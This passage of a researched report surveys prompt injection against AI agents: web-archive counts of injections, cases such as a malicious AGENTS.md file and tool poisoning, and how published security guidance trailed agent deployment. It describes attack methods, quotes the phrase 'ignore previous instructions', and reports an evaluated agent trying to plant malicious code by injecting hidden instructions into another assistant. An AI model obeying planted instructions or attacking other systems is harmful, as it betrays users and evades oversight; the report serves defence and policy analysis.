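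Google patched every flaw Zenity reported in Chrome with Gemini, and Perplexity fixed the one that exposed the PC. The other companies sometimes said they couldn't reproduce a flaw, had seen it before or didn't think it worth fixing. Those answers may be reasonable in some cases, but users remain exposed to flaws that researchers have described in public.

Demonstrations like these are good evidence that popular products have exploitable weaknesses. Their number is a poor measure of how often real attacks happen, because it depends on how many researchers are looking and how many firms want publicity for their security products. Researchers also rarely announce that they attacked an agent and failed.

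### Injections on public web pages

Attempted attacks are easiest to find on the public web. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, which archives snapshots of two to three billion web pages each month. Google's team first searched for typical phrases, such as those that tell an AI to ignore its instructions. They then used Gemini to check whether each suspicious passage fit the context of its page, and people reviewed the results. They needed this filtering because most of the initial matches came from research papers and articles about prompt injection.

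Many of the real injections were harmless. One was an instruction for any AI reading the page to change its tone, and another was a request for AI summaries to include useful context. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over their competitors. Some site owners wanted to keep AI out, and one tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several attempts to delete all the files on a user's computer. It thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work, and most of the people behind the malicious injections seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. Researchers had published much better data-theft techniques in 2025, but Google saw no significant use of them.

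Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of malicious injections rose by 32%. If that rate continued, the number would roughly triple in a year (1.32^4 ≈ 3.0). But Google doesn't give the absolute numbers, and a rise from 25 to 33 would mean much less than one from 25,000 to 33,000. The size of the archive also varies from month to month, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this.

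For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched some 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases, and then checked the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected devices brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table groups these by aim. Some had more than one aim, so the figures add up to more than the total.

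| Aim of the injection | Number |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 |
| Stop AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

The most common injection told the AI to return random numbers. The injections meant to disrupt included 157 with destructive commands, such as one to delete a database. Of the 13 that tried to steal data, nine only asked the AI to reveal its system prompt.

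Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether 100 of the injections worked by having 13 models summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT followed it 0.6% of the time, and small open models given plain text followed it 8% of the time. Some pages were too long for some models to process, so a low rate didn't always mean resistance. The models also had no tools, so the test doesn't show what a full agent would have done.

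These figures suggest that, in ordinary browsing, an agent that read 100 random pages a day would encounter one of these injections roughly every three and a half years. If the share that aim to steal data is the same as in the full collection, the agent would encounter a data-stealing injection about every 4,000 years and would probably ignore it.

Agents don't read pages at random, and criminals choose where to place their attacks. The stranger who emails Maria knows that her agent will probably read the message. No web archive includes her mailbox, and Common Crawl also leaves out most social media. A malicious site can also show an injection to AI agents and an innocent page to everyone else.

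The search method also partly explains why the injections look so crude. Both teams searched for familiar phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which leading models have learned to resist. Both searches would probably miss subtler wording like that of EchoLeak's email, which was worded for a human reader. The counts are therefore a lower limit, and probably least complete for the most dangerous attacks.

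### Attempts with something to gain

Other evidence shows people using injections where they expect an immediate benefit. Microsoft (2026) reported a growing trend of companies or others trying to plant promotional recommendations in AI assistants' memories, and warned that "Summarize with AI" buttons may be used to do it. A planted recommendation is less alarming than a stolen payroll file, but it relies on the same weakness as the memory attack from July and can keep influencing the assistant long afterwards.

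Some injection attempts target AI systems that look for malicious software. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the internet company found scripts on its service containing hidden instructions meant to mislead its AI-based detection and help the scripts escape notice.

Coding agents are attractive targets because they run commands and often have access to passwords. Criminals have used malicious OpenClaw skills to spread programs that steal data. The security firm LMG Security reports in a blog post, *AI vs. AI* (2026), that an AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project while being evaluated by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent reportedly realised that an AI assistant helped to run the project, and tried to attack the assistant with instructions that it could read but people couldn't see.

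### A malicious file in the Downloads folder

The clearest case that comes close to a criminal compromise dates from October 2026. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code look for an AGENTS.md file, in which developers leave instructions about a project. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the security firm Forever Security found a malicious one in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions to install a malicious software package and send out session tokens, which let whoever holds them use an account without logging in.

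Forever Security couldn't establish how the file got there. It assumes the customer's browser downloaded it from a compromised website, since a site can put some kinds of file in that folder without the user's approval. The firm reproduced the attack on both Codex and Claude Code.

TechRadar's article on the attack doesn't make clear whether the customer's own agent obeyed the file. The headline suggests that the attack succeeded, but the article says that Forever Security saw it in the wild and stopped it before it did any meaningful damage. This was a contained compromise if the agent had started to install the package, but only an attempt if the firm found the file first. The tests on Codex and Claude Code show only that the attack could have worked.

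Either way, the case is more worrying than most injections on the web, because the attackers wanted something valuable and put their instructions in a file that agents normally obey. Training a model to ignore outsiders won't help much if the harness passes it the outsider's file as the developer's instructions. Forever Security sees no bug for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch, and advises users not to start an agent in the Downloads folder. The file is dangerous mainly to people who let an agent work there, which limits the attack.

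The malicious package was apparently two years old and came from an earlier campaign. The attackers seem to have found a new way to deliver existing malware, which takes less work than inventing a new attack.

### What hijackings cost

Neither EchoLeak nor the AGENTS.md case provides a figure for losses. Microsoft found no victims of EchoLeak, and Forever Security says it prevented serious harm in the AGENTS.md case. Both could have done much more damage, but an estimate of potential damage is a poor substitute for a measured loss, especially when it comes from a firm that sells protection.

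Losses are also hard to attribute to an agent. If Maria's agent leaks a password and a criminal uses it a month later, her company may record the incident as a stolen password and never learn that an agent was involved. To trace the break-in to the agent, investigators would need to find the original email, see that the agent had read it and connect that with the later login.

A company can't easily judge whether connecting an agent to its payroll drive is worth the risk. To estimate how likely a hijacking is and what it would cost, the company would need to know how many agents with similar access were in use, how many were hijacked, and how much each hijacking cost. A count of malicious web pages doesn't provide these figures.

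### Why there has been no public disaster

One explanation is that criminals have easier ways to make money. Google favours this view, arguing that attackers weigh effort against reward and that injection used to be difficult and unreliable. Even a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out the attacker's task. The web data fits this explanation fairly well. People used injections to promote products more than a hundred times as often as they used them to steal data, which suggests that they knew about the technique but saw easier gains in marketing.

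If this is right, the protection may not last. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents grow more capable and criminals automate their work. The 32% rise is consistent with that prediction but covers too short a period to confirm it. SQL injection attacks also took years to peak, which is another reason for caution.

Agents may also have had too little access to be worth attacking. PromptArmor's data suggests that this is changing quickly. Between early May and the end of June 2026, the number of actions available through ChatGPT's connectors rose from 7,148 to 20,214, and the share that could change data rose from 27.6% to 31.5%. But PromptArmor doesn't show how many people had connected these actions to an agent, or how often those people also let the agent read untrusted text.

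Defences probably explain part of the low success rate. Commercial models ignored nearly all of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues tested, and approval requests may stop some attacks that fool the model. But blocking an attack doesn't remove the malicious web page, so defences can explain a shortage of attempts only if criminals have tried, failed and given up, or expect to fail.

Under-reporting by victims can't explain why researchers have found few data-theft attempts in the web archives, because they can find a malicious page without a victim's help. Either criminals are making few such attempts on public pages, or they're making attempts that a search for familiar phrases misses.

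Attacks on agents through email and company documents may well be under-reported. An employee targeted by EchoLeak would have had little reason to suspect anything, and many of the winning attacks in Gray Swan's competition also hid what the agent had done. A company that discovers a hijacking may prefer not to disclose it. The absence of a famous case is therefore weak evidence that these attacks are rare, though a large company would find it hard to hide an attack that shut it down.

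The evidence is good enough to conclude that crude injections are common on the web but seldom aim at theft, and that commercial models usually ignore them. It can't show whether criminals lack interest because they have cheap alternatives or because agents have limited access, since both make an attack less profitable. It also can't show how many private attacks succeed. Companies that run agents could help by publishing how many suspected injections reached their agents and how many led to an unauthorised action, since only they can see what happens inside a customer's mailbox.

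## How far published guidance has trailed deployment

Nobody knows how often attackers succeed against deployed agents, so the bodies that write security guidance have had to advise companies without that information. Some researchers think these bodies also started too late. In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) count 14 months from the release of MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, to the first government framework for agents. Whether that is unusually long depends on which dates one compares.

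### Products and guidance side by side

The table pairs the main agent releases with the guidance available at the time. Most product dates come from Zhang and colleagues. OWASP is a non-profit community that publishes ranked lists of security risks for software developers. The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose cyber security agencies often issue joint advice.

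| Date | Deployment | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Microsoft's Bing Chat reads web pages for its users (by February) | OWASP's first list for LLM applications; Five Eyes guide to developing AI securely |
| 2024 | Anthropic's Computer Use (October); MCP (November) | Five Eyes guide to deploying AI securely |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator, which uses web pages on a person's behalf | CAISI's tests of agent hijacking |
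| May 2025 | General release of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | — |
| August 2025 | — | NIST's plan for AI security controls |
| December 2025 | More than 10,000 public MCP servers | OWASP's list for agents |
| January 2026 | OpenClaw becomes popular early in the year | CAISI's request for information; Singapore's framework for agents |
| February 2026 | — | NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative and its concept paper on agent identity |
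| May 2026 | Security agencies report growing use of agents in critical infrastructure and defence | Five Eyes guidance on agents (1 May); China's policy on agents (8 May) |
| August 2026 | — | OWASP's updated list for LLM applications |
| September 2026 | — | OWASP's Agent Control Standard |
| October 2026 | — | US practices for incidents during AI training and testing; NIST's ten identity tenets |
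| November 2026 | — | NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks |

Several entries in the last column gave developers little or no advice. CAISI's work in January 2025 showed how to test an agent for hijacking, not how to secure one. Its request for information a year later was a list of questions, and CAISI accepted answers until 9 March 2026. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) describes the launch of a programme to help industry develop standards, particularly for identifying agents and limiting their permissions. Without these entries, the guidance written specifically for agents starts with OWASP's list of December 2025, followed a month later by Singapore's framework, which has risk tiers for agents.

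Commentators disagree about which government document came first. Zhang and colleagues say it was Singapore's. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) makes a narrower claim, that the guidance of 1 May was the first from the Five Eyes specifically on agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the US incident practices of October 2026 the first government effort on the risks of agents, although they came five months after the Five Eyes guidance. Those practices also address a different problem, agents that break their operators' rules without anyone telling them to, and they treat an action caused by a prompt injection as one the agent was told to take.

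Zhang and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, never mentions agents, while Crowell & Moring says the Act already classifies some highly autonomous agents as high-risk. Both may be right, since a law can cover agents without using the word. Software that screens job applicants, for example, is high-risk under the Act whether or not it is an agent. But a risk category doesn't explain to developers how to prevent a hijacking. A newer EU duty to report security problems in digital products began on 11 September 2026, but *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as "aimed elsewhere".

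Developers had general advice much earlier. OWASP's first list for LLM applications and the two earlier Five Eyes guides all came out before MCP. But developers lacked advice for software that takes actions, and OWASP's separate list for agents didn't exist for most of 2025. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project's leaders as saying that a model's risks belong on that list once it has tools, memory and consequences.

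### MCP's release and the spread of agents

MCP spread quickly because it saves developers a lot of work. Without a common standard, connecting N applications to M tools can take N × M separate integrations. With one, each application and each tool needs only one integration, for a total of N + M. Ten applications and twenty tools would need 30 integrations instead of 200.

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 without authentication, so the standard gave a tool's server no way to check who was calling it. An update in March 2025 added authentication. In April, researchers described "tool poisoning", in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. The model reads the description to decide when to use the tool, but the user normally doesn't see it. Critical flaws in two widely used MCP programs became public in June and July, one of them in a program with more than 437,000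 downloads. All of this happened before OWASP published its list for agents.

Late guidance can't explain the missing authentication, though. Developers had known for decades that a server should check who is calling, and MCP's maintainers added the check nine months before OWASP published its list. Tool poisoning is a better example of a problem that needed new advice, because in older software a tool's description was only documentation.

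By December 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues, MCP had more than 10,000 public servers, and its software kits had over 97 million downloads a month. Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by November, six months after its general release. These figures, which come from Anthropic, show that interest grew very fast, but they are poor measures of how many organisations use agents. One company's automated systems may download the same kit thousands of times, and a public server may have no users. Revenue is closer to actual use, but it doesn't show what access customers gave the agent.

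Surveys of AI use don't show how widely agents are deployed, because they also count companies whose staff only use chatbots. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that 47% of organisations have security controls specific to generative AI, but that figure also covers controls for chatbots. Crowell & Moring cites a prediction by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years. That would be 75 million agents across the 500 companies, but the total depends heavily on what Gartner counts as one agent.

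Official sources are vaguer still. CAISI's request for information asked how to track the volume of agent traffic on the open internet, which suggests that the US government had no good count in January 2026. In May, the joint Five Eyes guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), described agents as increasingly operating in critical infrastructure and defence but gave no numbers. Agents clearly spread quickly in 2025 and 2026, but none of these sources shows how many were in use when guidance was published.

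### Fourteen months compared with earlier technologies

Zhang and colleagues compare agents with three earlier technologies.

| Technology | Start of the gap | End of the gap | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases behind websites | First description of SQL injection, 1998 | OWASP Top 10, 2004 | 6 years |
| Mobile apps | Launch of the iPhone, 2007 | OWASP Mobile Top 10, 2014 | About 7 years |
| Connected devices | Mirai botnet, 2016 | Government measures, 2020 | About 4 years |
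| LLM agents | Release of MCP, November 2024 | Singapore's framework, January 2026 | 14 months |

On these figures, guidance for agents came unusually early. Zhang and colleagues warn that the gaps aren't strictly comparable because they end with different kinds of document. The starting points differ at least as much. The first gap starts when somebody described an attack, the second when a product went on sale, and the third when attackers used the Mirai malware to take over many poorly secured devices. People had been buying connected devices for years before that, so a gap measured from their first sale would be much longer.

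These methods give different answers for agents. Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in February 2023. Counting from then to an OWASP list, as for SQL injection, gives a gap of less than a year for the LLM list and 34 months for the agent list. Counting from a product's release, as for mobile apps, gives 14 months from Computer Use to the agent list. Counting from a major attack, as for connected devices, gives no gap, because agents already have guidance but haven't yet had a public disaster like Mirai.

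The next table shows the gap, in months, recalculated for five starting points and four end points. The gaps in the last column are still growing because NIST hasn't published a draft of its security controls for agents.

| Start | OWASP's agent list (December 2025) | Singapore's framework (January 2026) | Five Eyes guidance (May 2026) | NIST's controls for agents (no draft by December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
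| Indirect injection described, February 2023 | 34 | 35 | 39 | 46 so far |
| Computer Use, October 2024 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 26 so far |
| MCP, November 2024 | 13 | 14 | 18 | 25 so far |
| Operator, January 2025 | 11 | 12 | 16 | 23 so far |
| Claude Code, May 2025 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 19 so far |

Where guidance exists, it trailed deployment by 7 to 39 months, depending on the dates compared. February 2023 is probably too early a start for agents, since Bing Chat could read a page but do little else. May 2025 is too late, because Computer Use and Operator were already available. The fairest comparison is perhaps from Computer Use, which could act on a user's computer, to OWASP's list, the first written for agents. That gap is 14 months, the same as Zhang and colleagues' figure, so their figure is reasonable even though MCP is an odd place to start.

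Every completed gap in the table is shorter than the four-year gap for connected devices. Guidance for agents was not unusually late in calendar time.

### Whether calendar time is the right measure

Zhang and colleagues argue that a 14-month gap may still do more harm than the longer ones did, because agents gain abilities and connections much faster than earlier technologies did. They add that a website's operators can remove harmful content after publication, but an agent may move money before anyone reviews its actions.

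Growth in use could matter more than the length of the gap. If use doubles every d months, a gap of T months contains T/d doublings. A six-year gap in which use doubles every year contains six doublings, and so does a 14-month gap in which use doubles about every ten weeks. MCP may have grown even faster. Zhang and colleagues say it started with a small number of servers, and if that number was 20, reaching 10,000 took about nine doublings in 13 months.

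The calculation is weak because it counts published servers rather than agents in use, and because Zhang and colleagues give no growth figures for websites or phones to compare it with. The harm done during a gap also depends on how many criminals exploit it, and so far there is little public evidence of large losses from hijacked agents. Faster growth is a good reason to want guidance sooner, but nobody has shown that this gap was more damaging than the earlier ones.

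A product can also change before guidance on it is published. MCP's maintainers revised the standard three times in its first year, in March, June and November 2025. PromptArmor's study of connectors found that the tools agents connect to also change quickly. Advice about a particular version may therefore be out of date when it appears, while advice such as "give an agent only the access it needs" lasts much longer. The share of time that up-to-date guidance was available for the products then in use might be a better measure than the date of the first document, though it would be harder to calculate.

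Even guidance that is published quickly may take years to have an effect. Zhang and colleagues treat OWASP's 2004 list as the end of the gap for SQL injection, but by David C's account the attacks peaked around 2010, about six years later.

### What US agencies haven't finished

Anyone looking for the latest US documents now has to search under two names. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", and agencies haven't altered their older documents. CAISI became CAISSI, which ExecutiveGov spells out as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The series number of NIST's taxonomy of attacks also changed, from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102. The new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), came out as a draft on 9 November and is open for comment until 18 December.

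The most important unfinished work is probably NIST's set of control overlays. An overlay selects and adapts controls for one kind of system from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which federal agencies must apply to their own systems. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. It planned to work on one use at a time and publish the first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025.

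NIST started with predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies, and released an outline for discussion in January 2026. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no draft for either kind of agent when NIST last updated it on 20 October 2026. That was 14 months after the proposal, as long as the gap that Zhang and colleagues measured.

NIST has produced more on identity, which covers how a system can tell which agent is calling, whom the agent works for and what it may do. If Maria's agent uses Maria's account, the company's records can't show whether she or the agent opened the payroll file. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on this. On 27 October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity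 Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST's project will end with a detailed practical guide, including example systems built from commercial products. But *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, still gives the status as "Soliciting Comments" and refers to a draft project description as not yet written. The page may be behind the work, but even so, companies can't expect the guide soon.

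Guidance on responding to incidents is at a similar stage. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to update NIST's main incident-response guide for AI and to write guidance for incidents involving agents.

Private organisations have filled some of these gaps. In September 2026, OWASP announced a control standard for agents. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that maintains a popular list of security controls, has published guides that adapt the list for agents and for MCP, according to Zawya's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides*. It wrote them with two security companies that sell related products. A company can therefore find detailed advice on agents without waiting for NIST, but it has to decide which publisher to trust.

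### Why guidance takes so long

Consultation accounts for part of the delay. CAISI gave the public 60 days to answer its questions about agent security, and NIST allowed 56 days for comments on the identity paper. The work that followed took much longer. The identity paper drew more than 600 responses, and the ten principles came nearly nine months after its publication. Six agencies in five countries had to agree on the Five Eyes guidance.

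Consultation also helps NIST, which wants companies to adopt its advice voluntarily, because they are more likely to do so if they helped to write it. OWASP can move faster partly because it relies on its members' judgement. Until 2026, its lists for LLM applications were based entirely on votes by practitioners. The August 2026 edition was the first to use incident records. It drew on 6,639 of them, but the vote still counted for 75% of the ranking.

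Guidance has also trailed deployment because the science is unsettled. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that standards for agents are immature, and that existing tests can give different results after small changes in wording. They think this makes it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Guidance published sooner could easily have been wrong. A standard written in 2024 might have required developers to test agents against AgentDojo's ready-made attacks, which CAISI soon showed to be far weaker than new ones. A standard written in mid-2025 might have recommended one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues later beat.

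Standards bodies also have trouble keeping up with the products. A committee that started work when Anthropic released MCP would have had to update its draft for authentication in March 2025, tool poisoning in April, and further changes to the standard in June and November. One solution is to publish short documents and revise them often. NIST has adopted this approach for the identity project, where it now releases material in stages and accepts comments continuously instead of setting deadlines.

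These reasons explain the delay in advice about injection better than the delay in advice about passwords and permissions. Researchers still disagree about how to make a model resist injection, so official bodies had good reason to be cautious. But in its August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, NIST writes that people commonly hand their own credentials to agents, that many agents carry access keys that stay valid for a long time, and that identity systems have had these problems for decades. Some standards for consumers' agents are still at an early stage, but companies can already issue credentials that expire quickly and allow only a narrow set of actions. Advice to do so didn't depend on new research and could have accompanied the first agents in 2024, but the Five Eyes agencies gave it in May 2026.

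## What the guidance recommends and whether it protects

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners made more than a hundred recommendations in their May 2026 guidance, of which credentials are a small part. NIST's principles for agent identity, OWASP's list of agent risks, and advice from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, are narrower. These four all favour limiting what an agent can do over trusting it to behave. There is much less evidence about how well this protects an organisation, or how many organisations do it.

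### The Five Eyes guidance

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs. In the agencies' example, a purchasing agent can reach a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then approve payments, and the records look normal because the agent was entitled to approve them.
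- Design and configuration risks come from a careless set-up. For instance, a support agent may check its permissions only when it starts, and keep relying on the result after an attacker has compromised one of its components.
- Behaviour risks cover actions the operator didn't intend, whether or not there is an attacker. An agent told to keep a system running might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
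- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, which let one agent's error or hijacking spread to others that trust it.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent or decision caused the harm.

The categories overlap. The theft of Maria's payroll file falls into at least three of them, because her agent had too much access, obeyed a stranger and left records that pointed to her.

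For privilege risks, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and the narrowest possible permissions, and checking those permissions at every request. They recommend restricting agents to approved tools, separating high-risk agents from the rest, and keeping logs where agents can't alter them. A person should approve actions that are harmful or hard to undo. The system's designers or operators must decide which actions those are, because a hijacked agent could decide that none needed approval. The agencies also recommend filters for prompt injection, but say that controls on input only "partially mitigate" the common risks.

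The agencies give their most restrictive advice in the introduction, where they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This would rule out Maria's assistant, because her mailbox and the company's files are sensitive. But in the conclusion they tell organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, and CISA, the US cyber security agency that co-wrote the guidance, used similar wording in its announcement, according to TechNation. The guidance also includes controls for high-stakes actions, which would hardly be needed if agents never took any. The agencies therefore probably expect organisations to expand what their agents do, but they set no threshold for when this is safe.

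Until standards and tests mature, the agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment before efficiency. An agent might move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, or prepare a payment for someone else to release. These measures protect well against deletion and partly against fraud, but not against theft, because Maria's company can't take back a payroll file once a stranger has it.

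### NIST's ten tenets for agent identity

The tenets that Booth and three co-authors published in October address four threats: impersonation, the gradual build-up of privileges, stolen credentials and prompt injection. Biometric Update's summary of the tenets suggests the following grouping:

- To prevent impersonation, each agent has its own identity, distinct from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it.
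- To limit excess privileges and the use of stolen credentials, an agent's access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- To limit prompt injection, what an agent may do is kept separate from what it decides to try, and a person becomes involved when the stakes rise.
- To support investigations, the system records the agent's actions in a log that the agent can't change and that reveals any tampering.

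NIST says that stopping a confused deputy attack requires combining several tenets. In Maria's case, the system would have to record that the agent was acting for her, withhold any access the task didn't need, and have software outside the model decide whether to allow each request. That software must be deterministic, so that the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer, however persuasive the email that prompted it.

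Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the company KloudStax, offers a more practical rule in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). An agent that does a job for the whole business, such as sorting support tickets, should have its own identity and permissions for that job alone. An agent that works for one person should also have its own identity, but each request should carry that person's identity too. If A is the set of actions the agent may take and U the set its user may take, the agent can take only those in both sets:

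A ∩ U.

If Maria is allowed to open the payroll file but her agent is not, the agent's request to open it fails. If both are allowed, the request succeeds even if a stranger prompted it. Thakker acknowledges this limitation.

NIST admits that present standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It explained in August that consumers' agents are especially hard, because an online shop may be unable to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's login. Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the tenets, said that standards are normally much more mature when his centre starts this kind of work, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. A company therefore can't yet buy a product that fully meets all ten tenets.

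### OWASP's list and denying tool calls by default

OWASP's list for agents contains ten risks. The first is goal hijacking, which includes indirect prompt injection. The others are tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, compromised components from suppliers, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust in agents, and rogue agents.

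OWASP's list for agents covers much the same ground as the Five Eyes guidance. The agencies warn that frameworks such as OWASP's list for LLM applications may miss attacks unique to agents, yet they mention the list for agents only in the further reading at the end.

The advice from SANS and AWS focuses on where to put the controls. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports that Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Eric Johnson of SANS and three AWS specialists want every tool call checked by a policy engine that is ordinary software. Their top priority is that the engine deny calls by default.

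Suppose Maria's company adopts this. Its rules allow her agent to read her mail, open files in the invoices folder and send messages to colleagues. When the stranger's email leads the agent to try to open the payroll file, the engine blocks the attempt because no rule permits it. Nobody had to foresee this attack or recognise the email as malicious. But if the email tells the agent to send a colleague a false message, the engine allows it, because the rules permit messages to colleagues. A looser rule that permitted email to any address would also let the agent send an invoice to the stranger.

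The company still has to write these rules, which was also a difficulty with CaMeL. Thakker suggests that a team new to using a coding agent start with a short list of forbidden commands. That is quicker, but it blocks only what somebody thought of. IBM's testers showed that even a list of permitted commands can fail if its author doesn't know everything those commands do.

If something goes wrong, the SANS and AWS guidance recommends that software revoke the agent's credentials, block its outside connections, disable its tools and restrict its data all at once. Circuit breakers would automatically suspend an agent that crossed a set threshold. To recognise unusual behaviour, a company should first record at least 30 days of normal activity, starting with its riskiest agents. Help Net Security points out that those agents are running in the meantime. The record may also go out of date quickly,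 because the connectors that agents use change often.

### Approval requests and second opinions from models

The main disagreement is about human approval. The Five Eyes agencies recommend it where errors could do serious harm, and their examples include outbound network connections, which an agent that browses or sends email makes constantly. NIST warns that asking for approval too often causes consent fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. It compares this to attacks that send someone so many login prompts that they eventually accept one.

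Coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands over four weeks in response to about 132,000 user requests, according to figures from the security firm BeyondTrust in Lebanon24's summary of an article the firm sponsored. That is nearly ten commands per request, so a developer who made 30 requests a day and had to approve each command would face about 290 approvals. Few people would read the last hundred carefully, and Anthropic's study of paid testers suggests that many would miss a dangerous command much earlier.

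SANS and AWS offer a reasonable compromise in which a person reviews high-impact actions and low-impact ones run unattended if confidence in them is high. Somebody still has to sort the actions, and the sorting can't depend on the model's own confidence, because a model misled by a forged approval may be very confident. NIST also mentions approving a "flight plan" in advance, so that people face fewer approval requests. This suits tasks the agent can plan before it reads any outside text.

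The sources also differ on whether one model should check another. The Five Eyes agencies recommend having a second agent compare new tasks with policy, and requiring several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes. SANS and AWS write that "the model is never the control". If an attack fooled each of two agents 10% of the time and their errors were independent, it would fool both 1% of the time. If they ran on the same model and read the same email, it might fool both nearly 10% of the time. The Five Eyes agencies also warn that a compromised agent can exploit consensus between agents. A second model may be useful as an extra check, but NVIDIA's testers repeatedly got past judging models, which supports the SANS and AWS position.

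### What a small organisation can use

The sources agree on most other matters. They recommend limiting agents' access, giving each agent its own identity and keeping records that agents can't alter. AWS and the Five Eyes agencies both advise extending existing security practices to agents instead of starting again.

The Five Eyes guidance is more helpful to a bank with a security department than to a firm of ten people. It doesn't rank its recommendations, so "limit privileges" appears in the same list as cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code. A small firm can't add such proof to a product it has bought. The guidance also leaves the firm to decide which tasks are low-risk, even though that decision determines whether it should use the agent at all.

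Advice published by the British business site New Business is easier to follow. It recommends giving agents the minimum access for the shortest time, limiting their scope, and deciding, before connecting an agent to real data, who can stop it. A small firm could do this in an afternoon if the product had clear settings. If it doesn't, the firm depends on the vendor's defaults. The most useful recommendation is then the agencies' advice to both vendors and operators that a system should stop and ask a person when it is uncertain.

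### The recommendations applied to AgentCorruption

AgentCorruption, the chain of flaws in Amazon's AgentCore, let an attacker get a public chatbot's credentials and use them to reach other agents. The table shows the estimated effect each recommendation would have had on this attack.

| Recommendation | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allow connections only to approved addresses | Prevented it | The chatbot couldn't have fetched its credentials, provided the rule also covered internal addresses. |
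| Deny tool calls by default | Prevented it if the rules checked addresses | The chatbot needed its page-fetching tool, so a rule that allowed the tool for any address would have let the attack through. |
| Tie credentials to the machine that requested them | Limited it | The attacker couldn't have used copied credentials from elsewhere, but could still have manipulated the chatbot. |
| Give each agent minimum permissions | Limited it | The credentials would have exposed little beyond the chatbot's own data. |
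| Separate high-risk agents | Limited it | The attack couldn't reach agents in another AWS account. |
| Monitor agents' activity | Limited it if somebody responded quickly | A help chatbot that starts reading other agents' conversations is behaving unusually. |
| Use short-lived credentials | Made little difference | The credentials were already temporary, and the attacker could have requested new ones. |
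| Require approval for the agent's risky actions | Made little difference | After the theft, the attacker no longer needed the chatbot, so its approval requests wouldn't have appeared. |
| Filter for prompt injection | Probably made little difference | A request to fetch a page can look ordinary. |

These are untested judgements about a known attack, but they suggest that a customer who restricted the chatbot's connections and permissions would have been well protected. The default permissions stayed too broad for about four months after the Five Eyes guidance came out. During that time, its advice on permissions could have helped any customer who read it and checked the default role.

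AgentCorruption is a favourable test of the guidance, though, because excessive permissions caused most of the damage. The guidance would help less if a forged approval led an agent to make a payment it was allowed to make. Meta's Rule of Two would require supervision in that case, and the Five Eyes agencies would have a person approve any high-impact payment, but both measures rely on a person noticing the forgery.

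### Evidence that the guidance works

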